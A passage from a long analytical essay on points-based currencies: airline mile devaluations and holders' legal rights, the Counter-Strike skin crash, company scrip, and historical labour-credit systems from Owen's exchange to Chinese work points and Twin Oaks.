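Unspent balances are large even where breakage, the share of points never redeemed, is low. *Design, marketing, and administration of credit card rewards programs* (2024), a policy statement from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, reports that Americans earned more than $40 billion in rewards on major credit cards in 2022. They held more than $33 billion at the end of that year, about ten months of earnings. The whole balance was exposed to devaluation, but people will lose less than that to breakage because they will eventually spend much of it.

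### Why devaluation pays, up to a point

Suppose an airline raises the price of a seat from 60,000 miles to 78,000. The price has risen by 30 per cent, so each mile buys 23 per cent less. A member who had saved exactly enough is now 18,000 miles short. If members hold a billion miles, for which the airline has already been paid, they could have claimed about 16,700 such seats before the change and can claim about 12,800 after it.

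In *The Financialization of Frequent Flyer Miles*, Goldfine (2024) argues that airlines profit by persuading people that points are valuable while limiting what the points buy, and that the whole business depends on this gap. An airline decides how many points exist, what they buy and when they expire, which gives it more control over its currency than a central bank has.

Delta's accounts suggest that the incentive has a limit. If Delta cut the value of every mile by 23 per cent, it could make a one-time saving of about $2.1 billion on the $9.3 billion it owed at the end of 2025. The true saving would be smaller, since some award passengers sit in seats that would otherwise fly empty. Delta's partners pay it $8.0 billion a year because cardholders want the miles. If the devaluation led partners to spend a tenth less, Delta would lose $0.8 billion a year, which would wipe out the saving in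 under three years.

An airline therefore has good reason to avoid a devaluation that drives cardholders away, but much less reason to avoid one they don't notice.

### Repricing, restricting and cancelling

In the early 1980s a passenger might get a free flight after twelve paid ones. Airlines later published charts of fixed prices in miles. In the early 2010s American Airlines charged as little as 12,500 miles for a one-way economy ticket from New York to San Francisco. A member could save towards a known price, but airlines offered few award seats on popular flights and none on "blackout dates" such as public holidays.

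From the mid-2010s most American airline programmes replaced their award charts with variable prices that roughly follow the cash fare. Members can now use miles for almost any seat, if they have enough. But without a chart, they cannot easily tell whether a flight costs more miles because it is busy or because the airline has devalued the currency.

Martone cites an industry survey of average economy award prices in 2019 and 2025. Some of the sharpest increases have been on partner awards, which are tickets that members buy with one airline's miles for flights on another. United raised some of these prices by up to 200 per cent in 2024, according to AwardWallet's *The U.S. DOT Announces Investigation Into Frequent Flyer Programs* (2024).

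| Award | Change in price | Change in what each mile buys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, average economy, 2019–2025 | Up 153% | Down 60% | Martone |
| Delta, average economy, 2019–2025 | Up 26% | Down 21% | Martone |
| American, average economy, 2019–2025 | Down 21% | Up 27% | Martone |
| United, partner first class, April 2024 | Up to 100% higher | Down by up to 50% | AwardWallet |
| United, partner business class, May 2024 | Up to 200% higher | Down by up to 67% | AwardWallet |

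American's members evidently benefited from the change. United told Bloomberg that about half of its customers had paid less for domestic economy awards than they would have under its old chart. Southwest's awards were so cheap in 2019 that they were still among the best value in 2025. Delta's 26 per cent increase matched general inflation.

A fairer measure compares the price in miles with the cash fare. If the cash fare for the 78,000-mile seat also rose from $600 to $660, the value of each mile fell from 1 cent to about 0.85 cents, a devaluation of 15 per cent instead of 23. The CFPB recommends this test to investigators, who can check whether prices in points have risen faster than prices in dollars, and whether the company's own accounts show a falling cost per point.

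In the best-documented change of 2025, Southwest switched its points from a fixed value to variable rates in March. For much of the programme's history, the fixed value had let anyone work out a ticket's price in points from its cash price. Six months before the switch, Southwest had defended the programme to Fortune (2024) by pointing out that its points never expire. They still don't, but they can lose a little value each year.

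Other programmes do let points expire, and an issuer can tighten this rule by shortening the deadline or requiring regular account activity. It can also restrict who may travel on a member's points or add a fee for transferring them. All of these changes increase breakage, the share of points never redeemed, without altering the advertised price of a seat.

The harshest thing an issuer can do is close a holder's account. By early 2020 Ari and Shanna Nachison each had more than 550,000 American Airlines miles, worth at least $5,500 at the usual estimate of 1 to 1.5 cents a mile. American closed both accounts and cancelled the miles, telling the couple only that they had broken the programme's general conditions, as Elliott (2026) recounts in *"Debanked" by your frequent flier program?* The Nachisons believed the airline objected to how many credit cards they had opened. They sued, and the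 case settled in 2025.

Elliott, a consumer advocate, hears mostly from people with grievances. Fewer than 1% of complaints to the US Department of Transportation in May 2023 were about frequent flyer programmes, so closures like this are probably rare. But they show that a member can do little when one happens.

### Five red skins for a knife

Valve, the publisher of Counter-Strike 2, caused a much larger loss in October 2025 without closing an account or raising a price. Players collect "skins", which change how their weapons look, and trade them for real money. They get skins by paying to open virtual cases. According to the odds published for the Chinese version, about one case in 156 contains a "red" skin, the highest ordinary grade, and about one in 385 contains a knife or a pair of gloves.

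Players could already swap ten skins of one grade for one of the next, but they couldn't trade up red skins. Valve's update let them exchange five red skins for a knife or gloves. At the odds published in China, opening 10,000 cases yields about 64 red skins and 26 knives or gloves. Trading in all those red skins would yield about 13 more knives or gloves, an increase of about 50%. Players could also immediately trade in the red skins they had accumulated over the years.

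The new rule tied the two prices together. If red skins cost $20 each, five of them cost $100, and few people would pay $400 for a knife they could expect to get in exchange for those five. Traders rushed to buy red skins, so their price jumped and people who already owned cheap ones made money. Knife prices fell, and knife owners lost a lot.

Estimates of the total loss range from about $1.7 billion to $3 billion, out of a market worth roughly $6 billion. The lower figures generally cover the first day, and the higher ones run to the lowest point of the crash. The estimates also differ because the websites that track the market use prices from different marketplaces and have to guess how many items exist. These websites multiply the number of each item by its latest price, so all the estimates overstate what owners could have received in cash, because prices would have collapsed if everyone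 had tried to sell.

The total recovered part of the loss within days. But it included red skins, which had risen in price, so the recovery gave limited help to anyone whose savings were in knives.

Valve had never promised to keep knives rare, and under its terms players license their items rather than own them. The update also had a reasonable purpose, since most players could not afford a knife and it gave them a cheaper way to get one. An issuer that looks after all its users will sometimes have to hurt the biggest savers, who will find it hard to tell whether it acted for other users or for itself.

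### What rights do holders have?

In the United States, consumer law gives members little protection when an airline devalues their miles. After American Airlines devalued miles that members had already earned, some members sued under an Illinois consumer protection law. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled in *American Airlines v. Wolens* that the state law did not apply, because Congress had barred states from regulating airline prices and services when it deregulated the industry in 1978. Members could still sue for breach of contract.

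However, airlines write the contract. Alaska Airlines' terms allow it to stop a member from redeeming miles she already has, "with or without notice", and American's terms state that miles are not the member's property. Martone reports that courts have since allowed airlines to reserve the right to change award prices retroactively. A contract claim is therefore useful only if the airline has broken a promise that it did not reserve the right to change.

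Binyomin Ginsberg tried another argument after Northwest Airlines cancelled his top-tier membership of its loyalty programme in 2008. He had contacted customer service 24 times in a few months, and Northwest relied on a clause that let it decide "in its sole judgment" whether a member had abused the programme. Ginsberg argued that every contract carries an implied duty to act in good faith. In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the deregulation law blocked this claim too. Elliott knows of no member who has sued and won reinstatement.

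That leaves the U.S. Department of Transportation, which has no rules specifically for frequent flyer programmes but can act against unfair or deceptive practices. It has been slow to do so. In an audit, the department's inspector general found that officials regarded changes without reasonable notice as unfair or deceptive. Yet when a passenger complained about a new fee announced two weeks ahead, officials only forwarded the complaint to the airline (Skift, 2016). In 2023 two senators complained that airlines were devaluing points under one-sided contracts (Fortune, 2023).

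In September 2024 the U.S. Department of Transportation opened an inquiry into the rewards programmes of American, Delta, Southwest and United. *USDOT Seeks to Protect Consumers' Airline Rewards* (2024) lists what the department ordered the airlines to hand over, including every programme change in the past six years, the average dollar value of a point, and the cost behind each fee. The department also asked how airlines react to each other's programmes and what happens to points in a merger. Pete Buttigieg, then transportation secretary, said many Americans thought of points as savings, though they were "controlled by a company that can unilaterally change their value".

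The airlines had about twelve weeks to reply, and a new administration took office soon afterwards. More than two years after the inquiry began, it appears to have produced no published findings, penalties or rules. *US-Verkehrsministerium schließt Datenschutzprüfung bei Airlines ohne Strafen ab* (2026) reports that the department closed a separate review of how the ten largest airlines handle passengers' data and imposed no penalties.

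Martone doubts that the department could ban devaluations, because the price of an award ticket is an airfare and Congress left airfares to the market. To stop airlines from raising prices in miles, officials would in effect have to set those prices. Martone would have them act against misleading advertising instead, such as award seats that appear in a search but that nobody can book. The argument is persuasive against price controls but less so against requiring airlines to give notice of a devaluation. Airlines could still charge whatever they liked after giving notice, and the department's own officials seem to have thought they could already enforce such a requirement.

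The CFPB took a very different view of credit card points in December 2024, warning that a card company may break the law by devaluing points customers have already earned, even if the small print allows it or a partner such as an airline made the change. It compared this to a bait and switch. It also objected to companies cancelling points for vaguely defined "gaming" or "abuse", which is close to what happened to Ginsberg.

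On paper, then, a cardholder has better protection than a passenger, even if their miles are identical. But the CFPB's statement only guides enforcement and creates no new rights. The statement was still in place in June 2025, after the agency's mass withdrawal of guidance, according to *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025), a review by the law firm Morgan Lewis. By then the agency's new leadership had closed its headquarters and told staff to stop working. State attorneys general can also enforce the underlying law.

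### When the employer owned the shop

Company scrip is a closer precedent than airline miles or game items for credits that buy essentials. In American coal towns around 1900, a miner who ran short before payday could draw part of his wages early, in tokens or paper that the company's store accepted. Other merchants might refuse them or take them only at a discount. The company often owned the miner's house as well. In popular memory, the store overcharged miners and kept them permanently in debt.

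The economic historian Price Fishback tested that picture in a 1986 article and found it exaggerated. Government surveys from the early twentieth century showed that company stores charged more than independent shops in some places, especially isolated ones, but often charged about the same as shops nearby. Many miners also received much of their pay in cash and were not trapped by debt.

Fishback's explanation was that mines had to compete for workers. Suppose a mine paid $4 a day and its store charged 10 per cent more than other shops. A miner who spent all his pay there could buy only what $3.64 would buy elsewhere. If a mine in the next valley also paid $4 but its store charged ordinary prices, the first mine would have to raise wages to $4.40 to match it. The company could take its profit through store prices or wages, but it could not offer workers much less overall than other mines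 did.

Competition protected miners only if they could move, so it offered less protection in a slump, when no other mine was hiring, or during a strike. In 1920 a coal company in Matewan, West Virginia, had armed guards evict miners who had joined the union, along with their families. The company was using its control of housing, not store prices, against people who had challenged it.

Miners also spent their scrip soon after they drew it, so they left little behind when they moved to another mine. Someone who had saved credits for old age over ten years would lose far more by leaving. Competition therefore protects future earnings better than savings. The same is true of airlines, where a passenger angry about a devaluation can fly with a rival next year but cannot transfer the miles she has already earned.

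### Which restraints survive when holders cannot leave?

The airlines defend themselves mainly by pointing to competition. Their trade association replied to the inquiry that consumers can choose their airline and that programmes are transparent, according to PYMNTS's *DOT Launches Inquiry Into Rewards Programs of 4 Airlines*. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in Ginsberg's case, expecting an airline that mistreated its most loyal customers to get a bad reputation and lose them to a rival. American's lower award prices, which may have been a deliberate attempt to offer better value, give this argument some support. However, Goldfine cites an estimate that four airlines carry about 80 per cent of domestic passengers, so customers have few alternatives.

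A sole issuer of credits for food and rent would have no rivals, and concern for its reputation would restrain it less than it restrains an airline. Delta has to protect the value of its miles because American Express can stop buying them and cardholders can switch to a card that pays cash. People who needed credits to eat would keep earning them however badly the issuer behaved. Threatening to stop work would help them only if the issuer needed their work, and automation may end that need.

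Advance notice is a cheap and fair way for an airline to protect members when it devalues their miles. AwardWallet praises Cathay Pacific for how it announced a devaluation in 2023, since members who know that a seat will soon cost 78,000 miles can still book it for 60,000. Notice would have done much less for Counter-Strike players, because the price of knives would have fallen as soon as Valve announced its plans. It would not help much with essentials either. A family can buy extra rice before the price goes up, but it cannot use next winter's heating in October, and few landlords would accept ten years' rent in advance.

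The best argument for leaving issuers some discretion is that they need to be able to correct their mistakes. A law against all devaluation would prevent one kind of abuse but make a glut like the babysitting co-op's harder to cure. An issuer can often start by awarding fewer credits for future work and leaving existing savings alone. This is slower than devaluation, and it fails if the goods behind the credits have run out, because then somebody has to take a loss. The rules can at least settle in advance who will take it and require the issuer to show that the shortage is real.

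Published accounts would be useful even without competition. An issuer could report each month how many credits it takes to buy a fixed basket of food, rent and medicine, much as the CFPB suggests tracking the cost of a point. Holders would then notice a gradual devaluation. To reverse it, they would need a court or an elected body whose power the issuer could not remove by rewriting its terms.

The right to exchange credits for cash would protect holders more, because they could spend their money elsewhere. American law already gives this right to workers whose employers count piecework in tokens. It would protect a household only if there were other shops and landlords to use and the issuer had enough money to pay. An issuer that had to redeem its credits on demand could not quietly make them worth less than cash, but the credits would then be so much like money that people might reasonably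 ask why it didn't just pay in money.

Closing an account would be far more dangerous than devaluing its points. A bank that closes an account has to return the balance, and the law can require it to send a notice, but an airline can keep the miles and refuse to explain. If a household relied on points for food and rent and the issuer could do the same, a false accusation of fraud could leave the family hungry before anyone had heard its side. The issuer would need to give its reason, allow an appeal to somebody independent, and keep supplying food until the appeal was over.

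## Have labour credits ever replaced wages?

The scrip that American miners spent at the company store was an advance on their dollar wages. Some reformers and governments have tried to replace money wages entirely with credits that people earned by working and exchanged for what they needed.

### Owen's exchange and Marx's certificates

Robert Owen, a mill owner turned socialist, opened the National Equitable Labour Exchange in London in 1832. Craftsmen brought in goods they had made and received notes denominated in hours, which they could spend on other people's goods. Valuers added the cost of the materials to the usual wage for the work and converted the total into hours at sixpence each. A chair that took four shillings' worth of wood and eight hours of work at sixpence an hour was therefore priced at 16 hours. The valuers were still relying on the market wages that the notes were supposed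 to replace. Buyers quickly took goods valued below the shop price and left overvalued ones on the shelves. Few food sellers joined, so it was easier to buy a chair with the notes than a loaf of bread. The exchange closed in 1834.

Karl Marx proposed another system in his *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875). In the first stage of a communist society, workers would receive certificates for the hours they worked, minus a deduction for new equipment, schools, health care and people unable to work. If the deduction were a quarter, someone who worked 40 hours could draw goods that had taken 30 hours to make. The certificates would not circulate, so Marx did not consider them money. He acknowledged that equal pay for equal work would leave a worker with several children worse off than a single worker. He also thought the certificates should reflect how intensely people worked, but did not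 say who would measure this. No country has adopted them. Soviet economists drafted plans for a labour unit in 1920 and 1921, but the government went back to money before trying it.

### How Chinese work points became food

Soviet collective farms later credited members with "labour-days" and shared out what was left after deliveries to the state. The Soviet government replaced this with guaranteed monthly pay in 1966. China used a similar system for far more people. Nearly all Chinese villagers belonged to communes from 1958 until the early 1980s, and by 1975 the communes contained about five million production teams of 25 to 30 households. Each team farmed the land, issued work points and divided the harvest.

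One of the most detailed accounts is *Study of a production team in north China in 1969 and 1970* (Wei, 1992), written by a former points recorder. It describes a team of 278 people in Nanwu, a village between Beijing and Tianjin. They got more than 90 per cent of their necessities from the team, so points did replace wages there.

Ghosh (2025), in *Work Points in the People's Republic of China, 1950s to the 1980s*, explains that the work-point system gave every rural task a number, usually from 1 to 10 for men and from 1 to 9 for women. In Nanwu, a committee assessed each person twice a year. At first, a strong man earned six points a day and a strong woman five, year-round. Some people turned up more often in winter because the working day lasted about six hours, compared with about twelve in summer. In 1970, the team raised the summer rates to ten and eight. A woman who stayed at home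 with her children earned no points.

A point was a share of whatever the team had left at the end of the year. Suppose a team has goods and cash worth 20,000 yuan to distribute, and its members have earned 200,000 points. Each point is worth 0.10 yuan, so someone with 2,000 points receives 200 yuan. If the team leader had given everyone 20 per cent more points, there would be 240,000 points worth 0.083 yuan each. The same person would have 2,400 points, still worth 200 yuan.

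If only she received the extra 400 points, however, her share would rise to about 239.50 yuan, entirely at her neighbours' expense. Members therefore had good reason to check each other's points. According to Li's *Institutions and Work Incentives in Collective Farming in Maoist China*, in many villages the recorder read out the day's points in front of the people who had worked together, and the accountant posted monthly totals.

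Members also lost out when the team gave points for work that added nothing to its harvest. Nanwu's team regularly sent a few young men to dig flood defences for the state. The state fed and housed them, but the team credited their points, which was in effect a tax on the whole village. If 5 per cent of a team's points went to such workers, everyone's points were worth about 5 per cent less than if the state had paid them.

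The value of a point also depended heavily on where people lived. The villagers Li quotes remembered ten points being worth as much as 1 yuan in Zhejiang, on the fertile east coast, and as little as 0.03 yuan in a poor part of Gansu. Nobody knew the exact value until the year's accounts were complete.

#### Why rations weakened the link with work

Teams distributed much of their grain by family size. In Nanwu this share was 70 per cent, and families received the rest in proportion to their points. In Wei's example, the team has 15,000 kilograms of wheat to distribute, and two families have four members each. In one, two young parents and a grandfather all work, while in the other only the father does.

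| One summer's wheat in Nanwu | Three workers | One worker |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned, January to May | 1,690 | 840 |
| Wheat for family size | 151 kg | 151 kg |
| Wheat for points | 127 kg | 63 kg |
| Total | 278 kg | 214 kg |

The second family earned half as many points as the first but received 77 per cent as much wheat. But the team charged families for their rations. At the end of the year it added up the value of a family's points, subtracted the price of everything the family had taken, and paid the difference in cash. In Wei's example, the family with three workers earned points worth 437 yuan in a year and took goods worth 303 yuan, so it received 134 yuan.

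Extra work should therefore have brought a family more cash even if its ration stayed the same. This incentive failed when the team had no cash to pay out. It was also weak for families whose points did not cover their food, because an extra day's work only reduced a debt they might never have to repay. Only two of the 40 or so families in Wei's team were in debt in 1969, but the problem was presumably worse in poorer teams. Cash was also of limited use, because the state controlled the grain trade and villagers could not legally buy more grain on the market.

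The commune also reduced differences between teams. It limited how much grain each team could distribute, and it let poor teams count more of their cash towards the value of a point than rich teams could. A team that worked harder than its neighbours therefore could not keep all of the gain. Ten points ended up worth between 1.08 and 1.40 yuan in Nanwu's five teams.

In 1958, communes had gone much further, serving everyone free meals in mess halls regardless of how much they worked. In Nanwu the grain ran out within months, and the national famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. Free meals were only part of the cause. Officials had taken people away from the harvest to make steel, set impossible targets and requisitioned grain that villagers needed. After the famine, the government made small teams responsible for their own accounts and tied income more closely to points.

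### How could a team tell how hard people worked?

Teams often awarded points for time worked. In some villages in Henan, a man earned two points for working before breakfast, four for the morning and four for the afternoon. Li's interviewees describe how people could put in the time without doing the work properly. After a tractor had ploughed, people worked in a row, breaking up the remaining lumps of soil with rakes. They struck each lump several times while the team leader watched, but when he left, some struck once or twice and walked on. People sent to weed could pass a hoe over the grass without cutting it.

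When the team paid by the piece, people raced each other to cut wheat or transplant rice. A villager in Hebei estimated that four people on piece rates did the work of five on time rates. But they also worked carelessly, and the leader had to keep adjusting the rates. In one village, people earned a point for gathering 5 kilograms of grass in early spring, when it was scarce, but needed 8 kilograms in summer.

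Some teams asked members to judge each other's work at a meeting, held daily or about once a month. Neighbours often knew more than the leader, but many preferred to keep quiet because they were relatives and friends who had to go on living together. They put pressure on the slowest workers, who might find that nobody wanted them in a group, but they also mocked people who worked too fast. Li concludes that most people aimed to do work that was just good enough.

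The team leader could make people repeat bad work or give them eight points instead of ten, but he couldn't dismiss them. Many leaders favoured their relatives, though usually within limits. One villager recalled that a leader might send his elderly father to guard the melon garden, where he could sit in the shade and eat melon.

### The dispute over incentives

The economist Justin Lin thinks the main weakness of the points system was the difficulty of supervising farm work. In *The Household Responsibility System in China's Rural Reform* (1989), he argues that with perfect supervision, points would have made people work too hard.

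To see why, suppose the team with 20,000 yuan and 200,000 points has 100 members with 2,000 points each, and one of them weeds so carefully that the harvest is worth 10 yuan more. If nobody notices, she gets a hundredth of the increase, or 0.10 yuan. If the recorder notices and gives her 10 per cent more points, she gains almost 20 yuan, nearly twice what she added to the harvest, because the extra points also entitle her to more of what everyone else has grown.

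Lin believes that Chinese teams were much closer to the second case. The work was spread over several acres and several months, and a poor harvest might be due to bad weeding or bad weather. Watching everybody closely would have taken too much time. Dong and Dow used a model of mutual supervision to estimate that a sample of teams spent 10 to 20 per cent of all labour time supervising each other between 1970 and 1976, the equivalent of 10 to 20 full-time supervisors in a team of 100. That is a large share, though lower than comparable estimates from aggregate data.

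Kung (1994), in *Egalitarianism, subsistence provision, and work incentives in China's agricultural collectives*, agrees that the flat pay gave people too little incentive, but argues that teams chose it because their members were poor. The state took so much from agriculture that families with many children or old people could not have lived on what they earned. Rations kept them fed, and time rates spread work and income more evenly than piece rates would have.

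According to Li, one team in Jiangsu in the 1970s handed over more than 40 yuan a year per member to the state in taxes and compulsory sales, which was more than half of what members received from the team. Eisenman (2018), in *Commune Kabuki*, argues that the communes held back villagers' income, mainly through the points system, and invested it in modernising agriculture, which raised productivity throughout the 1970s but left villagers poor.

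Lin's and Kung's explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Better measurement of work would have helped if the problem was supervision. If it was poverty, a team that measured work perfectly would still have had to feed families who couldn't earn enough, and it could have given more of the food to the best workers only if the state had taken less.

The economist Louis Putterman used 1970s records from teams in Hebei to test whether people responded to pay. Li reports that Putterman found income broadly followed points and members worked more when they expected to earn more. But *The supply of labour by individuals to a Chinese collective farm* (Burkett and Putterman, 1993), which looked at individual members of five teams in Dahe commune in 1979, found that differences in expected earnings had no significant effect on how much labour people supplied. This may be because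 egalitarian pay made the differences too small. The results also suggested that members did much of the work by choice and another significant part under pressure from the team. Lin's argument is about how hard people worked once they were in the field, which neither kind of evidence settles.

In 2014, students and staff from seven universities interviewed 131 former team members from 16 provinces for Li's own study. Many remembered loafing under time rates, but several insisted that only a few people in each team always shirked. Li concludes that, outside the most radical years and the poorest areas, the link between points and income was strong enough to make people work hard for their living.

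The interviews undermine the common picture of villagers who hardly worked, but they are weak evidence of how much effort was lost. The interviewers chose their own relatives, neighbours and acquaintances, who were recalling events at least 35 years earlier and may be generous about the habits of their own village. Li acknowledges that the evidence is anecdotal. A team could also lose a fifth of its output even if most members were conscientious, since people can work to a "just good enough" standard without being lazy.

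### What the move to household farming can show

In the official story, 18 households in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided up their team's land in 1978, and their grain harvest rose to 3.6 times the previous year's. Some researchers dispute the details. Under the system that spread across China over the next five years, a family farmed its own plot, delivered a fixed quota and kept the rest. The family no longer needed points, because it received the full benefit of any extra work. About 14 per cent of teams had switched by the end of 1980 and 98 per cent by the end of 1983.

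Agricultural output rose by more than half between 1978 and 1984. But the state also paid higher prices for crops, factories supplied much more fertiliser, and better seeds became available. Economists have tried several ways to separate these effects.

McMillan, Whalley and Zhu (1987), in *Incentive Effects of Price Rises and Payment-System Changes on Chinese Agricultural Productivity*, used national figures and a model in which farmers choose how hard to work. They calculated how much output had risen beyond what extra land, labour and equipment could explain, estimated how much of this came from higher prices, and credited the rest to the new payment system. By their estimate, team members had worked as if they received only a third of the value of what their extra effort produced.

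Other researchers compared provinces, since some switched sooner than others. *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth*, by Sun and Chen, reviews this work and adds new estimates. A later study by Lin had found a large effect, but it measured how many teams had switched by the end of each year, after most of that year's crops were already in. Xu used the previous year's figure instead and found no significant effect. Provinces may also have switched early because of how their farms were already doing. Sun and Chen tried to account for this by using only the differences in timing that they could attribute to droughts and floods the year before.

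| Study | Method | Estimated effect of household farming |
|---|---|---|
| McMillan and colleagues | National productivity, 1978–1984 | Three-quarters of the 37 per cent gain |
| Lin's later study | Provinces, by year-end adoption | About half of the growth in output, 1978–1984 |
| Xu | Provinces, by the previous year's adoption | No significant effect |
| Sun and Chen | Provinces, using past droughts and floods | Crop output about 31 per cent higher |

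None of these estimates is secure. McMillan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the new system's effect includes gains from new technology and from letting farmers choose better crops. Sun and Chen assume that last year's drought affects this year's harvest only by encouraging teams to switch, but a drought can also kill oxen and empty reservoirs. They also dropped their controls for nationwide changes from year to year because their method worked poorly with them, which makes it harder to rule out other national causes, such as better seeds.

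Lin's 1989 paper has more direct evidence. Government surveys showed that growing an acre of wheat took 155 days of labour in 1980 and 100 in 1983, even though farmers were ploughing less land by tractor. Lin infers that people were putting more effort into each day. Team members earned points for turning up, however, so part of the fall could simply be because they had been recording days on which there was little to do, whereas a family gained nothing by spending an extra day in its own field.

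Critics also point out that grain output stayed below its 1984 level for the next four years. Incentives could still have been important, because people who start working harder raise output once, not every year. Household farming probably raised output substantially, but how much of the increase it caused is uncertain.

The change is weaker evidence against credits themselves, because families replaced points with ownership of the surplus, not with wages. A labourer on a fixed daily wage has just as little reason to pull weeds. A private farmer would also have faced Lin's problem of supervision, but could have hired fewer people or sacked the worst ones. The Chinese experience shows the harm in making large groups share the results of work that is hard to measure.

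### A commune that kept its points

Zhoujiazhuang, a township in Hebei, refused to divide its land. In November 1982, more than 3,000 household representatives signed a petition with their fingerprints to keep the commune. Its leader, Lei Jinhe, persuaded a senior official to allow it a trial year, and it has remained a collective since. Lau describes how it works in *Revisiting Collectivism and Rural Governance in China*.

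Zhoujiazhuang township distinguishes more than 372 kinds of farm work and records daily what each member does. This detail seems to have helped, because members agreed the rates in advance and could see why a harder job earned more. Each of the township's ten brigades also has production targets, and brigade members share a bonus if they exceed them or a penalty if they fall short. Mao dismissed the system as a "philosophy of triviality", and Zhoujiazhuang had to abandon it until 1978.

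In 2018 the township distributed 244 million yuan among its 13,922 people, or about 17,500 yuan each. The average income in rural China that year was lower, at about 14,600 yuan, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The township also provides low-cost housing, clinics and support in old age. Lau, who admires the commune, reports that its assets, collective funds and income per person are above average for a township, and that its public services are in better order than those of most neighbouring villages, which divided their land. But Lau gives no figures for these other places, and the commune's success may owe much to able leadership, fertile fields or its position 50 kilometres from the provincial capital.

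Zhoujiazhuang now uses points mainly to calculate pay in yuan. The money comes from fruit, milk, factories and rent from a commercial complex the commune built in 2014. Members may also take jobs elsewhere or start businesses without giving up their membership. Some of them have become much richer than their neighbours, and since the mid-2010s some members have pressed to divide the land. The commune responded by paying everyone 500 yuan a year, about what a member's share of the land would earn from staple crops.

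### Twin Oaks and East Wind

In 1967 admirers of *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, bought a farm in Virginia and founded the Twin Oaks community. Skinner had imagined a society that ran on labour credits and needed only four hours of work a day. GEO's *Working on the Good Life at Twin Oaks Community*, a member's account from about 2001, describes how labour credits worked there when the community had nearly a hundred people.

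Each member owed 45.5 hours of work a week, including cooking, cleaning, laundry and childcare. Time off sick also counted. In return, members received housing, food, health care and a small allowance on equal terms. Credits could not buy a larger room or a better dinner. Members who worked more than the quota saved the extra hours for holidays, on top of the almost three weeks a year that everyone received. They could also transfer hours from their holiday balances to each other, for example in return for help building a bookcase.

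In Skinner's novel, an hour spent cleaning sewers earned one and a half credits and an hour in the flower garden only a tenth of one. Twin Oaks also tried varying credits by job. When members set the rates together, they argued about whose job was worst. They then let each person rate jobs by personal taste, but two people canning tomatoes side by side could earn different amounts, which seemed unfair. The community settled on one credit an hour for all work, as time banks do.

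Equal credit worked better at Twin Oaks than Skinner expected because tastes differ. Some members would rather rake sludge at the sewage plant than sit through a three-hour meeting. Everyone took a turn at washing up, and if nobody wanted a job, the community found another way to do it or did without. Childcare was the one exception to equal credit. A child needs care 24 hours a day, so full credit for every hour would have filled the quotas of nearly four adults. The community gave partial credit instead, depending on the child's age.

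Twin Oaks had a similar problem to the Chinese team with too many points. Some members wanted credit for exercise or hobby groups. If everyone earned three credits a week for exercise, the quota would have to rise from 45.5 to 48.5 hours to get the same cooking and farming done. Members who preferred to read in their free time would then have to work three more hours or take up exercise. Other members asked for a lower quota, but few people wanted to give up homemade cheese or volunteering at the soup kitchen to get it.

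Members recorded their own hours, and some rounded up. The essay argues that it is hard to cheat much when members work for the friends they had dinner with the night before. That is plausible in a community of a hundred people who chose to live together. Members also had less reason to cheat than Chinese villagers did, because cheating gained them only a few hours of free time, whereas extra points in a Chinese village could buy grain.

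East Wind, which people from Twin Oaks founded in the Missouri Ozarks in the 1970s, uses much the same system. In recent years it has had roughly 70 members and a quota of about 35 hours, including some hours in the businesses that earn its money. As at Twin Oaks, members get housing, food and health care.

In *Living Walden Two* (2005), a study of communities inspired by Skinner, Hilke Kuhlmann argued that these communities rewarded capable and hard-working members too little, and that this contributed to high turnover. In Twin Oaks's early years, roughly a quarter of members left each year. At that rate, members stay about four years on average, and the community has to keep training newcomers. Turnover has since fallen.

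The member's essay supports part of this criticism. Twin Oaks sometimes struggled to find managers, because the job brought responsibility without extra credits. When some members proposed paying managers more, others objected, and most seemed to prefer equality. Members can reply that many people join in their twenties without intending to stay for life, and that leaving is not always a complaint about pay. Twin Oaks has lasted for more than half a century, so the lack of personal rewards has evidently not destroyed it, though the community may have lost some of its best organisers as a result.

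### Size, freedom to leave and outside money

| Case | Size | Freedom to leave | Measurement of work | Source of ordinary money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen's exchange | One London market and a few branches | Complete | Valuers' estimates | Members' other trade |
| Chinese production teams | About 5 million, of 25–30 households | Very little | Time, pieces or neighbours' judgement | Crop sales to the state |
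| Zhoujiazhuang | 13,922 people | Yes, and members may work outside | Detailed daily records | Farm produce, factories, rent |
| Twin Oaks | Nearly 100 people | Complete | Members' own records | Hammocks, tofu and other businesses |
| East Wind | About 70 people | Complete | Members' own records | Nut butters and other products |

China is the only country where labour credits supported hundreds of millions of people, and most of them had no alternative. Two carpenters in Wei's team did have one. They could earn 2 yuan a day plus meals in other villages, three or four times what their neighbours made. The team let them go only if they exchanged between a quarter and half of their earnings for points, at a rate of ten points for every 2 yuan, although ten points were worth only 1.08 yuan in 1969. The carpenters accepted because their families had no other source of grain. For a time in 1970,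 the team stopped them from working in other villages at all.

Freedom to leave protects members from such treatment, but it makes equal pay harder to sustain, because the people who could earn most elsewhere have the most to gain by leaving. Twin Oaks copes partly by choosing its members and replacing those who leave. A country could do neither, and it would have to include people who disliked the system, most of whom could not easily move abroad.

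All of these systems also used ordinary money. At Twin Oaks, about a third of the work earned cash, which paid for what members could not make themselves, such as medicine. If machines had done the work that earned cash, the quota could have fallen to about 30 hours a week. The remaining work would have been mostly cooking, gardening, childcare and other services for one another, which are similar to the tasks people expect a credit scheme to reward after automation.

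Such work is also hard to measure. An issuer can weigh wheat but has no comparable way to measure how patiently someone sits with a confused old man all afternoon. If it pays by the hour, some carers will do as little as the villagers who waved their hoes over the weeds, and if it pays by the visit, some will hurry. At Twin Oaks, members would notice poor care because they live with the person who needs it. A national issuer would have to rely on inspectors, neighbours' judgement, or reports from old people who might be afraid to complain about their only visitor.

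## Can points share out goods by need instead of work?

Chinese production teams used points to reward work, but they handed out much of their grain by family size. Since 2005, American food banks have bid for truckloads of donated food with "shares", a currency they receive based on poverty in their area rather than work. Farms, manufacturers and supermarkets have already supplied the food, so the shares only determine who gets it. A government distributing goods made by machines would face a similar task.

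Feeding America, the charity that runs the auctions, calls them the Choice System. Its network includes about 200 regional food banks, most of which pass food on to local pantries and soup kitchens.

### The queue that shares replaced

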